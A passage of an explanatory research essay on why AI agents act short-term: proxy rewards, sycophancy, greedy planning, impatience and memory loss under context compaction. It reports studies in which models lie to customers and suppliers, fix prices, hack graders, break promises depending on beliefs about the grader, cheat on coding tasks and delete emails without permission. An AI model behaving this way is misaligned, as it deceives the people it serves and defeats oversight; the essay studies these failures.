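| Claims the printer works | 5 | $10 | −$15 | −$5 |
| Admits that it doesn't | 3 | $0 | $20 | $20 |

If the reward is the sum of all customers' ratings, training favors the lie, although it costs the shop $25. This happens even if the episode lasts all year without discounting, because neither the returned printer nor the lost purchases affect the reward. If the customer also chatted with the agent on later visits, losing her would lower the sum of the ratings. It could still raise the average, since customers who leave stop giving ratings.

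Rewarding a proxy can do damage even when the developer also rewards the real result. If the reward is the year's profit plus a bonus for each rating point, the lie earns the agent more than honesty once the bonus exceeds $12.50 per point. Critics of quarterly earnings targets make a similar complaint about how companies judge managers.

### Ratings given before the consequences

Developers often use human ratings as a proxy when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. The raters usually choose before anyone has acted on either answer.

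*Position* (2026), which calls for language models designed around users' well-being, argues that such ratings favor agreement and reassurance because these feel good immediately. The ratings are also cheap to collect, while long-term outcomes are rarely measured. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) review research on what ratings can miss, including a year-long study of cancer specialists who at first became more productive with AI but gradually lost expertise. They present no new experiment and don't blame model training alone for such effects.

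OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, on April 24. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. It wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

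A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. As in the printer example, adding a proxy can change which answer scores highest even if the better measure remains.

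The checks before release had a similar weakness. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on a trial with a small number of users, which had gone well. It had judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of measure it had added to training. It had no test specifically for flattery.

OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell from the episode how much the ratings contributed. It's also unclear whether timing was the problem, because some users may enjoy flattery just as much after six months and would give the same answer then. Testing whether timing matters requires asking for the same rating at two different times.

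### The same rating before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with shopping chatbots in *RLHS*. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, chose whether to buy, and picked the better of two conversations. In one condition it picked right after the conversations, and in the other it first learned how the purchases had turned out.

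They collected 11,000 such comparisons for each task and used them to train small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also scored each customer's actual outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the score.

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, the customer's satisfaction rose during training while the real score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to make false claims. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, and the chatbot said that two of the products had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained on later ratings told the customer that none of them had it.

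Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two kinds of chatbot. Each person had a requirement for their purchase, and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the purchase met it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
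| Real score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first rating would see almost no difference between the chatbots, and might choose the one that misled its customers.

The customers in this experiment cared about the outcome and weren't impatient, but they had to guess what the outcome would be, and the chatbot could influence their guesses. Simulated outcomes remove that influence if the simulator uses the product's real features and isn't given the chatbot's claims. The simulator may make mistakes, but the chatbot can't gain by lying about the product, because the lie doesn't change the simulated outcome.

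People in the human study learned the outcome moments after deciding, and that outcome was one fact about one product. By contrast, losing a customer in month eight could have dozens of causes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

### Judging a reply by the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, kept the measures the same and changed how far ahead they looked. They argued that training on single replies encourages a model to answer at once, even when a question to the user would lead to a better result. Their reward for a reply m is

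reward(m) = expected value of R(conversation so far + m + next w turns)

where R scores a whole conversation. It adds up success at the task and a judge model's score for engagement, then subtracts a penalty for length. To estimate the expected value, they had GPT-4o mini play the user and continue the conversation for up to w turns.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model writes complete code at once, but it guesses the details and removes common words that the user needed. The trained model asks about such details first, then writes code that passes every test. A judge that saw only the first replies rated the complete but wrong code higher. The reward was higher for the questions, especially when it covered the next two or three turns.

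Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the original model, both with and without an instruction to ask questions. The table gives results for the version trained on fresh simulated conversations.

| Task | Before training | Instructed to ask questions | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a document to the intended one (0 to 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
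| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers to math problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

In a study with 201 people writing documents, the trained model raised their satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 percent. Ratings of the original model fell as the conversations went on.

On the document task, setting w = 0 meant that the reward applied the three measures only to the immediate reply. Looking one to three turns ahead with the same measures produced better documents in shorter, more engaging conversations, so the improvement came from applying the measures later.

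On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 percent, but it answered only 72 percent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 percent. Further training might fix this, but a model can evidently learn to do too much for the sake of later turns as well as too little. Three turns is also far shorter than a business year, which takes about 2,000 turns.

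### Training for sales, votes and engagement

A business is more likely to reward sales than the approval that ratings measure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini simulated the audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each read two messages and chose one.

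El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what audience members thought of each message. They then used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The table shows results for the second method. False content means misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two settings.

| Setting | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
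|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

These gains are modest, since the untrained model would win 50 percent of contests against itself. Populist language also became more common in the campaign statements, rising from 26.7 to 29.9 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent for Llama. Posts that encouraged harmful behavior rose from 1.6 to 1.9 percent for Qwen and from 1.0 to 1.4 percent for Llama. Across the five kinds of content and two models, only Llama's disinformation on social media fell. The models became more deceptive despite instructions to stay truthful.

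El and Zou report that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. These headline figures make the tradeoff in sales look worse than it was. Both are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The 14 percent rise is also from a very low starting rate and amounts to about three more false pitches per thousand.

With the second method, Llama won about 59 more sales per thousand contests than an even split would give. Each of the three extra false pitches would have to lose the seller almost 20 later sales to cancel that gain. Most of the improvement probably came from better writing. People also preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, so the gain wasn't limited to the simulated audience.

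Each contest consisted of a single message, and no customer ever came back. When the trained model invented a silicone case for a watch, no buyer received the product and discovered that the claim was false. This isn't short-horizon behavior by the definition used here, because the lie had no later penalty under the objective. It could become short-horizon behavior if the model kept inventing product details in a business with returning customers.

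Some training for seller agents has a similar structure. *Learning to Sell* (2026) describes training a 30-billion-parameter model to negotiate with three buyers over three items, using at most seven messages in total. The reward combines keeping to the constraints with getting as much as possible from the buyers. It rose from −0.329 to 0.407, above GPT-5.4's 0.309. For a given price, a reward like this is the same whether the buyer leaves satisfied or never deals with the seller again.

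### Code that passes its tests

Software is a clearer case of an early measure missing later problems. Developers often reward coding agents when their code passes a set of tests, which can happen long before anyone has to change that code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed parts of real programs, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. They then had an agent solve a further problem, starting from either the agent's version or the original human one.

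Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, solving 45.2 percent of problems in one benchmark when it built on human code and 32.0 percent when it built on its own. Results on the smallest benchmark mean little because the comparison used only 16 problems, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points there was a difference of two problems. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted the gap better than standard measures of code quality, which mostly failed to explain it.

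A reward based on the original tests would have given both versions full marks, so an agent couldn't learn from it to write the version that is easier to build on. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) also discusses tests that miss defects, and cites an experiment in which agents' pass rates fell from 80 to 38 percent over 98 linked stages of work.

But Patel and colleagues didn't vary how the models were trained, so they can't show that test-based rewards caused the problem. The agents may be worse programmers than the people who wrote the originals. The agents may also have seen the public human code during training, which would make it easier to work with.

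### Learning what the grader rewards

A model trained on a poor proxy might learn the more general habit of looking for whatever earns a high score. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct. When checks were rare, they learned to say that every answer was correct. In another, the reward depended on how many phrases a summary shared with a reference text, and models learned to write less useful summaries that scored well. Some of these tricks carried over to new tasks.

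Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied whether models keep promises for the sake of a score. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. One copy read invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy read the reverse. They then gave each copy a task it couldn't finish without a restricted tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

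The two copies behaved similarly early in training, but late in training the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a separate test of coding style, late snapshots also followed the grader's supposed preferences more than early ones did, while the model's preferences between other authorities changed little.

An agent like this would protect a customer's trust only if it expected the grader to value that trust. Its horizon would then depend on when it expects someone to check the result. If it believes the grader looks only at this week's sales, it may behave as if next month didn't matter, even after a year of training. However, the experiment tested promises within single tasks and used a model without the safety training that companies add before release.

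### From short conversations to a year in business

Andon Labs has suggested that training explains the misconduct in Vending-Bench. In its post on Claude Fable 5, it wrote that models want to behave badly "if their training environment rewards them for it", but don't want to think of themselves as bad. As evidence, it cites what the model wrote and how often it colluded. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run pursued it as "market stabilization".

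In these records, the model justified conduct it had called wrong. Andon Labs didn't examine the training data or the rewards, so the records don't show where the tendency came from. Anthropic found that business training had contributed to Opus 4.7's dishonesty, which is better evidence that training matters, but it didn't say whether the reward in that training measured early results.

Agents can also misbehave when their task doesn't reward it. *Evolving Deception* (2026) tested agents that bid against each other for work. Before any further training, they deceived in more than 84 percent of cases. When GPT-5 agents were explicitly allowed to deceive, their bids became more deceptive, but the agents were no more successful. The agents' earlier training may have encouraged the deception, but so may the many exaggerated bids in the text they learned from.

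Rewards that come late can also encourage dishonesty. TechRepublic reported that Claude Opus 5 lied to suppliers and still set what was then a record average balance. Training on the year-end balance might therefore encourage the same lies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding only the final state leaves the steps in between unconstrained, which lets agents find shortcuts.

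Different early measures should also produce different mistakes. A model trained to please people in the moment should be too generous with refunds, since customers dislike being refused. Claude Sonnet 3.7 fits this pattern, because it kept giving discounts in Anthropic's office shop, but Opus 5 did the opposite and paid almost no refunds. Training on early profit could explain Opus 5's refusals, but so could its belief that refusing had no penalty. The research on ratings is therefore weak evidence that early rewards trained agents to refuse refunds.

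### Telling a bad proxy from a short episode

The earlier example of the $3 refund can help separate some of these explanations. Suppose the agent knows that the customer will leave if refused the refund, and that only the final balance counts. Agents trained in three different ways should then make different choices, if the habits they learned in training carry over to the test.

| What training rewarded | Refund with 40 weeks left | Refund in the last week |
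|---|---|---|
| Customers' immediate ratings | Pays | Pays, at a loss |
| Cash three weeks after each decision | Refuses | Refuses |
| Cash at the end of the year | Pays | Refuses |

An agent that pays in both cases has probably learned to seek approval, or to treat customers fairly whatever the cost. To help distinguish these motives, a researcher could ask the agent about a harmless request that customers would like but that loses money all year.

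An agent that refuses in both cases is harder to diagnose, because two kinds of training could have taught it to ignore the customer's later purchases. Its training episodes may have stopped after three weeks, or they may have run all year with a reward that counted only the first three weeks after each decision. A developer would have to change the training to find out which. Longer episodes with the same reward would fix the problem only if the episodes had been too short. If the agent kept refusing, the developer could keep the long episodes and reward the final balance instead.

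Another possibility is that the agent has no fixed horizon and adopts the one it expects the grader to use. Højmark and colleagues' method could test this. A developer could give one copy of a model invented documents about graders who check a shop's balance after a month, and give a second copy invented documents about graders who check after a year. If both copies were told they had the full year and only the first refused the refund, its belief about the grader would be the cause.

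## Step-by-step choice and impatience in language models

An agent could also act for the short term because of how it makes decisions, whatever its training rewarded. At each step, it may take the option with the best immediate result without working out where it leads. Computer scientists call this greedy choice. Or the agent may be impatient, meaning that it looks ahead but gives later money too little weight.

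Suppose an agent running a shop has to choose between two headphone suppliers this week. The cheaper headphones earn more at first, but many of them break. Next week, the agent can either keep its prices or run a promotion.

| This week | Profit | Next week | Profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap supplier | $100 | Keep prices | $20 | $120 |
| Cheap supplier | $100 | Run a promotion | $10 | $110 |
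| Better supplier | $60 | Keep prices | $90 | $150 |
| Better supplier | $60 | Run a promotion | $120 | $180 |

A greedy agent picks the cheap supplier because $100 is more than $60, then keeps its prices because $20 is more than $10. It finishes with $120 when it could have had $180. An impatient agent that looked ahead would pick the cheap supplier only if it valued a dollar next week at less than 40 cents today.

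Choosing one step at a time does no harm if the agent's scores already include later results. An agent that scored the suppliers at $120 and $180 would pick the right one without any search. The harm therefore depends on whether a model accounts for later steps when it judges the next one.

### Planning with all the facts available

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that language models usually fail to plan ahead when they reason step by step. They had models answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts, one link at a time. Every network contained a path to the answer, and nothing in it was random or hidden, so any failure had to come from how the model chose its links.

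The researchers compared four ways of choosing. The greedy method took the link that looked best at each step. Beam search kept several partial paths open, but ranked them by how good their steps had looked so far. Lookahead briefly simulated what would follow each option. The researchers' own method, FLARE, simulated paths several steps long (three by default) and had a language model score each path as a whole. It used those scores to revise its estimate of the first step, took only that step, and then planned again.

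Some of the networks contained traps, which were first steps that looked good but led away from the answer.

| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 56% | 1.6 | 5% |
| Beam search | 72% | 2.0 | 11% |
| Lookahead | 24% | 2.8 | 22% |
| FLARE | 18% | 3.2 | 30% |

The first step mattered most. When Wang and colleagues forced a correct first step, the methods did about equally well, and when they forced a step into the trap, all of them failed. Across three sets of questions, FLARE gave 11 to 12 percentage points more correct answers than greedy choice.

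They also proved that greedy choice can do arbitrarily badly. For any fixed set of scores that ranks one action above another, there is a world where the higher-ranked action leads to nothing and the other leads to as large a reward as you like. Looking one step further is enough to find the reward in some of these worlds. But this is a worst case, and any limited lookahead can fail in a similar world if the reward is far enough away. In the refund example, the lost purchases take six weeks to add up to $3, which is about 230 turns in Vending-Bench 2, so a search three commands deep would not find the loss. The search would have to move in steps of weeks instead of single commands, or rely on a good estimate of what comes later.

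The experiment shows that greedy choice leads to worse results, but it is weaker evidence that language models choose greedily by default, because the experimenters imposed the greedy method as one of the conditions. A model that reasons freely can consider later consequences in its written reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it weighed the risk of bad reviews before keeping Bonnie's $3.50.

Training can also provide much of the benefit of search. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an ordinary agent succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8 percent. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4 percent without search.

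### Knowing the right action and taking another

A model can work out the best action and still not take it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models a row of buttons with different average payoffs, which the models could learn only by pressing them. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the two larger models tried about 65 percent of the buttons and the smallest tried 40 percent. The models settled early on the best button they had found.

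In another test, the largest model had to use a standard formula that adds a bonus for buttons it has rarely tried. It identified the right button in 87 percent of cases. Yet even when its calculation was correct, it pressed the right button only 21 percent of the time. In 58 percent of cases it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this second figure at 64 percent.)

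"Greedy" here has the narrower meaning of trying too few options. Pressing an unknown button is a kind of investment, since it may reduce the reward now but gives information that is useful later. A model may neglect it out of habit, even if it doesn't prefer early rewards. When Schmied and colleagues had the models try every button once at the start, the largest came close to the best standard method, so it could use the information well but didn't gather it on its own.

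They then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning. Both came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button, and the share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward for each new button it tried raised that share further, from about 50 to 70 percent. So at least part of this greediness comes from training, and more training can reduce it.

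### Training or bidding for work

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a simulated labor market in which investment is an explicit choice. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bids for jobs or spends the round training a skill. Each training session closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's current skill and the maximum, so ten sessions raise a skill from its starting level of 0.4 to 0.79. Clients choose by price and reputation, and reputation depends on the quality of recent work. Pay is normally a flat fee, so better work brings in more money only later.

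| Agent | Rounds spent training | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9% | $727 |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | $703 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | $494 |
| Fixed rule that specializes | 20.8% | $375 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | $212 |

The two top earners hardly trained at all. This may not have been short-sighted, because training meant giving up a round and agents could also improve by doing jobs and even by losing bids. Llama 4 Maverick never trained and earned the least, but it also failed to bid consistently.

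Chiu and colleagues write that an agent thinking only one round ahead will bid too often, and that their ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) show this. The ablation they report adds or removes parts of GPT-5's prompt, including an instruction to plan over many rounds, but it doesn't limit how far ahead an agent looks. Versions with that instruction won an average of 13.9 percent of the market, compared with 11.1 percent for versions without it. Telling the model to assess its own abilities or to study its rivals helped slightly more.

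Agents given the complete prompt earned about $634, compared with $419 for GPT-5 agents told simply to reason step by step, even though they trained less often, in 7.1 percent of rounds rather than 13.9 percent. They trained more when they gave up little pay by doing so. In a simulated recession, when jobs were scarce and paid about $1, they trained in 25 percent of rounds, against 9 percent in normal times. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the prompt may partly have replaced planning that the model would have done anyway with more reasoning.

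### Patience about money

Researchers usually measure impatience by offering a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, includes a test in which the model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, a year or five years. The sums at which the model switches to the later payment imply an annual interest rate.

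The rates for 16 models ranged from 3.8 to 11.4 percent. GPT-5's rate was 4.9 percent, Claude Opus 4.5's was 5.3 percent and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's was 11.3 percent. Newer models chose more consistently. Adding a name for the user made almost no difference.

Older models were far less patient. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), an early GPT model's choices implied discount rates of roughly 170 to 220 percent a year, depending on the language of the questions. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that every model tested discounted future money more steeply than people do. These studies used different questions and methods, so better models may not explain all of the fall in rates.

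Some of the impatience in language models may come from imitating people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model wrote that it had answered by predicting when "many people" would switch to the later reward. Its answer described typical human behavior rather than a preference of its own.

Role-play also has a large effect on a model's patience. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, adapted an experiment in which children could eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could take one point and stop, or hold out for two points at the end. It held out in 75.9 percent of 19,200 runs. But many of the prompts had it play a child or someone who craved sweets. When the prompt included neither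 an age nor a craving, it waited to the end nearly every time.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, extended the test to eight models, most of them small or old. In about 82 percent of runs, the model held out to the end. As before, playing a child made models much more likely to give in. Models that gave in late often wrote that they were tired of waiting, although a language model doesn't tire. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models most likely reproduced how people write about self-control. Requiring a model to question itself before each decision slightly raised the risk of giving in.

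Emotional prompting or steering may also disturb these choices. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), several models steered toward sadness were no longer reliably more willing to wait when the reward for waiting was larger.

### Whether patience carries over to long tasks

Even the most impatient of these models should have paid the $3 refund if it expected a refusal to drive the customer away. With 40 weeks left, her $20 of future purchases is worth about $19 today at a discount rate of 11.4 percent a year, and still about $13 at 200 percent. If a refusal only sometimes drives her away, the agent should pay when the chance of losing her is above 15 percent with no discounting, or above 22 percent with discounting at 200 percent a year. Impatience about money would therefore change the decision only when that chance is between 15 and 22 percent.

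An agent might be less patient at work than its answers about money suggest. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) explains that researchers use simple choices between two options because these separate preference from effort, attention and planning. Running a business takes all three. An agent could value next month's dollar almost as much as today's and still refuse a refund because it never thought about next month.

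The little evidence that allows a comparison suggests that a model's stated patience poorly predicts how it acts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had an implied rate of 4.9 percent in *EconEvals*, but in the labor market Gemini trained about seven times as often as GPT-5. Two models are too few to be sure, and the tests may have used different reasoning settings. *EconEvals* also leaves open whether its rates apply in other contexts.

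A tester could check this directly with the refund. The agent would first choose between $3 today and $0.50 a week for 40 weeks, with no customer involved. Later, while running the shop, it would get a refund request with the same amounts at stake, from a customer who will certainly leave if refused. If the agent takes the weekly payments but refuses the refund, it has either failed to see that the two choices are the same or has some reason other than impatience for refusing.

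### What newer models have outgrown

Most of the evidence for greedy choice comes from models released in 2024. Wang and colleagues used Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Schmied and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models with at most 27 billion parameters. They expected larger models to behave similarly but had not tested the leading ones.

Later models seem to explore more. In a purchasing task in *EconEvals*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview tried a larger share of new plans than the older o4-mini, which tried more than o3-mini on the harder versions. But models that explored more didn't clearly score higher.

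Strictly greedy choice can't explain the best results of 2026. Claude Fable 5's investments reduced its software company's cash by more than a third before the business grew, and an agent that compared only next week's balances would not have made them. The stronger models in that simulation also predicted their cash more accurately.

The gap between knowing and doing has lasted longer. As a football manager, Claude Opus 4.8 still hoarded the cash it had planned to invest. Much like Gemma 2 in the button task, it had worked out a better action but didn't take it. It may have ignored its own conclusion or lost track of it between seasons.

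## Context limits and memory

An agent can see only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and this limit could make it act for the short term in three ways. It may forget an obligation, such as a promised refund. It may see that sales have fallen but no longer have the record of what it did to cause the fall. Or it may rush because it expects to run out of space in the window. Claude Opus 4.8 may have left its football club's cash unspent because its plan to invest had dropped out of its context window.

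In the first Vending-Bench, the 30,000-token context window filled up after an average of 32 to 57 days for seven of the nine models that Backlund and Petersson compared. At that rate, the window would hold only the last month or two of a full year. Windows have since grown to about 1 million tokens for models such as Claude Opus 4.6, but harnesses often keep much less than that because longer inputs cost more and models tend to use them less well.

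### One promise, four kinds of memory

Suppose that on day 100, an agent running a vending machine promises to refund a customer $3 on day 114. Whether the agent still has information about the promise by then depends on its harness.

The simplest harness drops the oldest messages. If it keeps 20 turns and a year takes 2,000 turns, the context window covers less than four days. If the agent promises on day 100 to pay on day 114, the promise is gone from the window by day 104, and nothing reminds the agent to pay when the day comes.

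Other harnesses have the model summarize its work when the window is nearly full, then delete the older messages and continue from the summary. This is called compaction. *RECAP* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which tells the model to concisely record its progress, key decisions, constraints and next steps. The model may omit the promise because only $3 is at stake. If it does, the promise never reaches the model again in that session, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains. A promise included in one summary can still be missing from the next, because the model writes each new summary from the last one.

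A third kind of harness lets the agent keep notes. The agent then has to write the promise down, keep it in the notes when rewriting them, read it at the right time and act on it. In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notes every day but never looked at the notes again.

The harness can also store the complete history outside the window and let the agent search it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes such a system. The promise is then never deleted, but the agent still needs a reason to search for it on day 114.

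Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured how often standing instructions survive when long records are shortened. They inserted instructions into records, mostly of about 100,000 tokens, and then shortened the records in several ways. On average, 17 percent of the instructions survived. Almost none survived when the researchers kept only the last five turns.

Wang and colleagues also told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. When a message prompted it to continue after compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. Forgetting therefore explains more than half of the deletions. Some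 of the others may have happened because the summary misdescribed the job, since at least one summary described it as deleting emails rather than suggesting deletions.

Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for this test. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models lose instructions too. In its tests, agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the first message. The agents' first summary omitted about one rule on average, and the tenth omitted about two. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 rules, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

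In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6 percent of users' instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. A shop agent's summary might similarly keep "order more cola" and lose "always honor a promised refund". A single promised payment is harder to classify because it is also a task still to be done.

A good final score can hide these losses. More frequent compaction did not measurably change how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did the task. In the program-building runs, agents began to cheat before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context, so missing rules don't explain why the cheating started.

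Saving the full history to a file didn't improve task scores either, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with the file. Wang and colleagues had more success when they attached a separate list of the user's instructions to every summary, which preserved more than 90 percent of those instructions.

### A startup with a 20-turn memory

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated startup in which memory matters for dealing with clients. An agent starts with $200,000 and runs the company for a year. It takes jobs from six clients and assigns eight employees to finish them on time. It sees only the last 20 turns, plus a scratchpad that the harness includes in every prompt.

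About a third of the clients are untrustworthy. They offer attractive pay, but once the agent accepts a job, the work grows to at least three times the stated amount, and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. Missing it costs 35 percent of the advertised pay, so a failed $5,000 job costs $1,750 and wastes the employees' time. Repeated jobs for a good client build trust, which can cut the work on later jobs by up to half.

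By the time a job fails, its original size may no longer be in the agent's context window. An agent that didn't write the size down can't tell that the client enlarged the job, and may blame its employees instead.

The study tested 12 models, three times each. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Average final funds | Notes written per 100 turns | Bankrupt runs out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
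| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 5.6 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 2.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Over $1 million | 10.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 4.6 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 0.4 | 2 |

According to He and colleagues, scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. The three best models detected that jobs grew after they had accepted them, wrote rules against working for those clients, and took far fewer bad jobs than the rest. In two-thirds of all runs, the model never wrote a note about avoiding a client. Half of the models took bad jobs more often than random choice would have, and bad clients accounted for 47 percent of bankruptcies.

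This doesn't prove that taking notes caused the success, because stronger models may take more notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5 but earned less than a tenth as much. The content of the notes also matters. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes a Pokémon game in which an earlier model noted that Weedle is a caterpillar, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept ten organized files, including one of lessons from its own failures.

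The evidence against bad clients also remained available. The agent could see each client's record of successes and failures at any time with a single command, and its permanent instructions told it to check for patterns of failure. An agent that kept signing with a client after five failures could have looked up those failures but didn't.

Some agents broke correct rules that were still in their context. Claude Opus 4.6 listed a client to avoid, then accepted a job from that client in August. Grok 4.20 noted that it was running out of money and then, with six days of funds left, took a job from a client whose jobs had always failed. In turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that it should do one task at a time, but it accepted four in turn 8. The rule was only one turn old, so the 20-turn limit can't be the reason. However, the permanent instructions told agents to run several tasks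 at once when possible, so Sonnet may have been following its operator instead of its own notes.

### Failures with the history in view

In two tests, a larger context window helped agents only up to a point or not at all, which suggests that forgetting is not their main problem. In 2025, Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini, an old model by now, windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory. YC-Bench, by He and colleagues, tested four models with windows of 20, 30, 40 and 50 turns. Three of them did best with 30 turns, and GPT-5.4 did best with 20.

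Backlund and Petersson also compared the day each model's context window filled up with the day it stopped selling. The correlation across the nine models was only 0.167, and they concluded that memory limits didn't cause the breakdowns. But the correlation is this low because of one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its window would have filled. Among the other eight, it is 0.81. That isn't good evidence that forgetting caused the breakdowns either, since a model that does more each day may both fill its window and get into trouble sooner.

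The timing is also a weak test of whether forgetting caused the failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its context window filled. That is late if long inputs were confusing it, but forgetting could explain the delay, because the harness starts dropping old messages when the window fills, and losing an important one might do no damage until weeks later. The written records are better evidence against forgetting. In many of the worst runs, the agent believed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and then tried to solve a problem that didn't exist.

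A long history can even contribute to failure. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple tasks of 100 steps. The models saw every earlier observation, action and reward, and their context windows were far from full. In many runs, the models did well for a while and then moved away from the stated goal, which researchers call goal drift.

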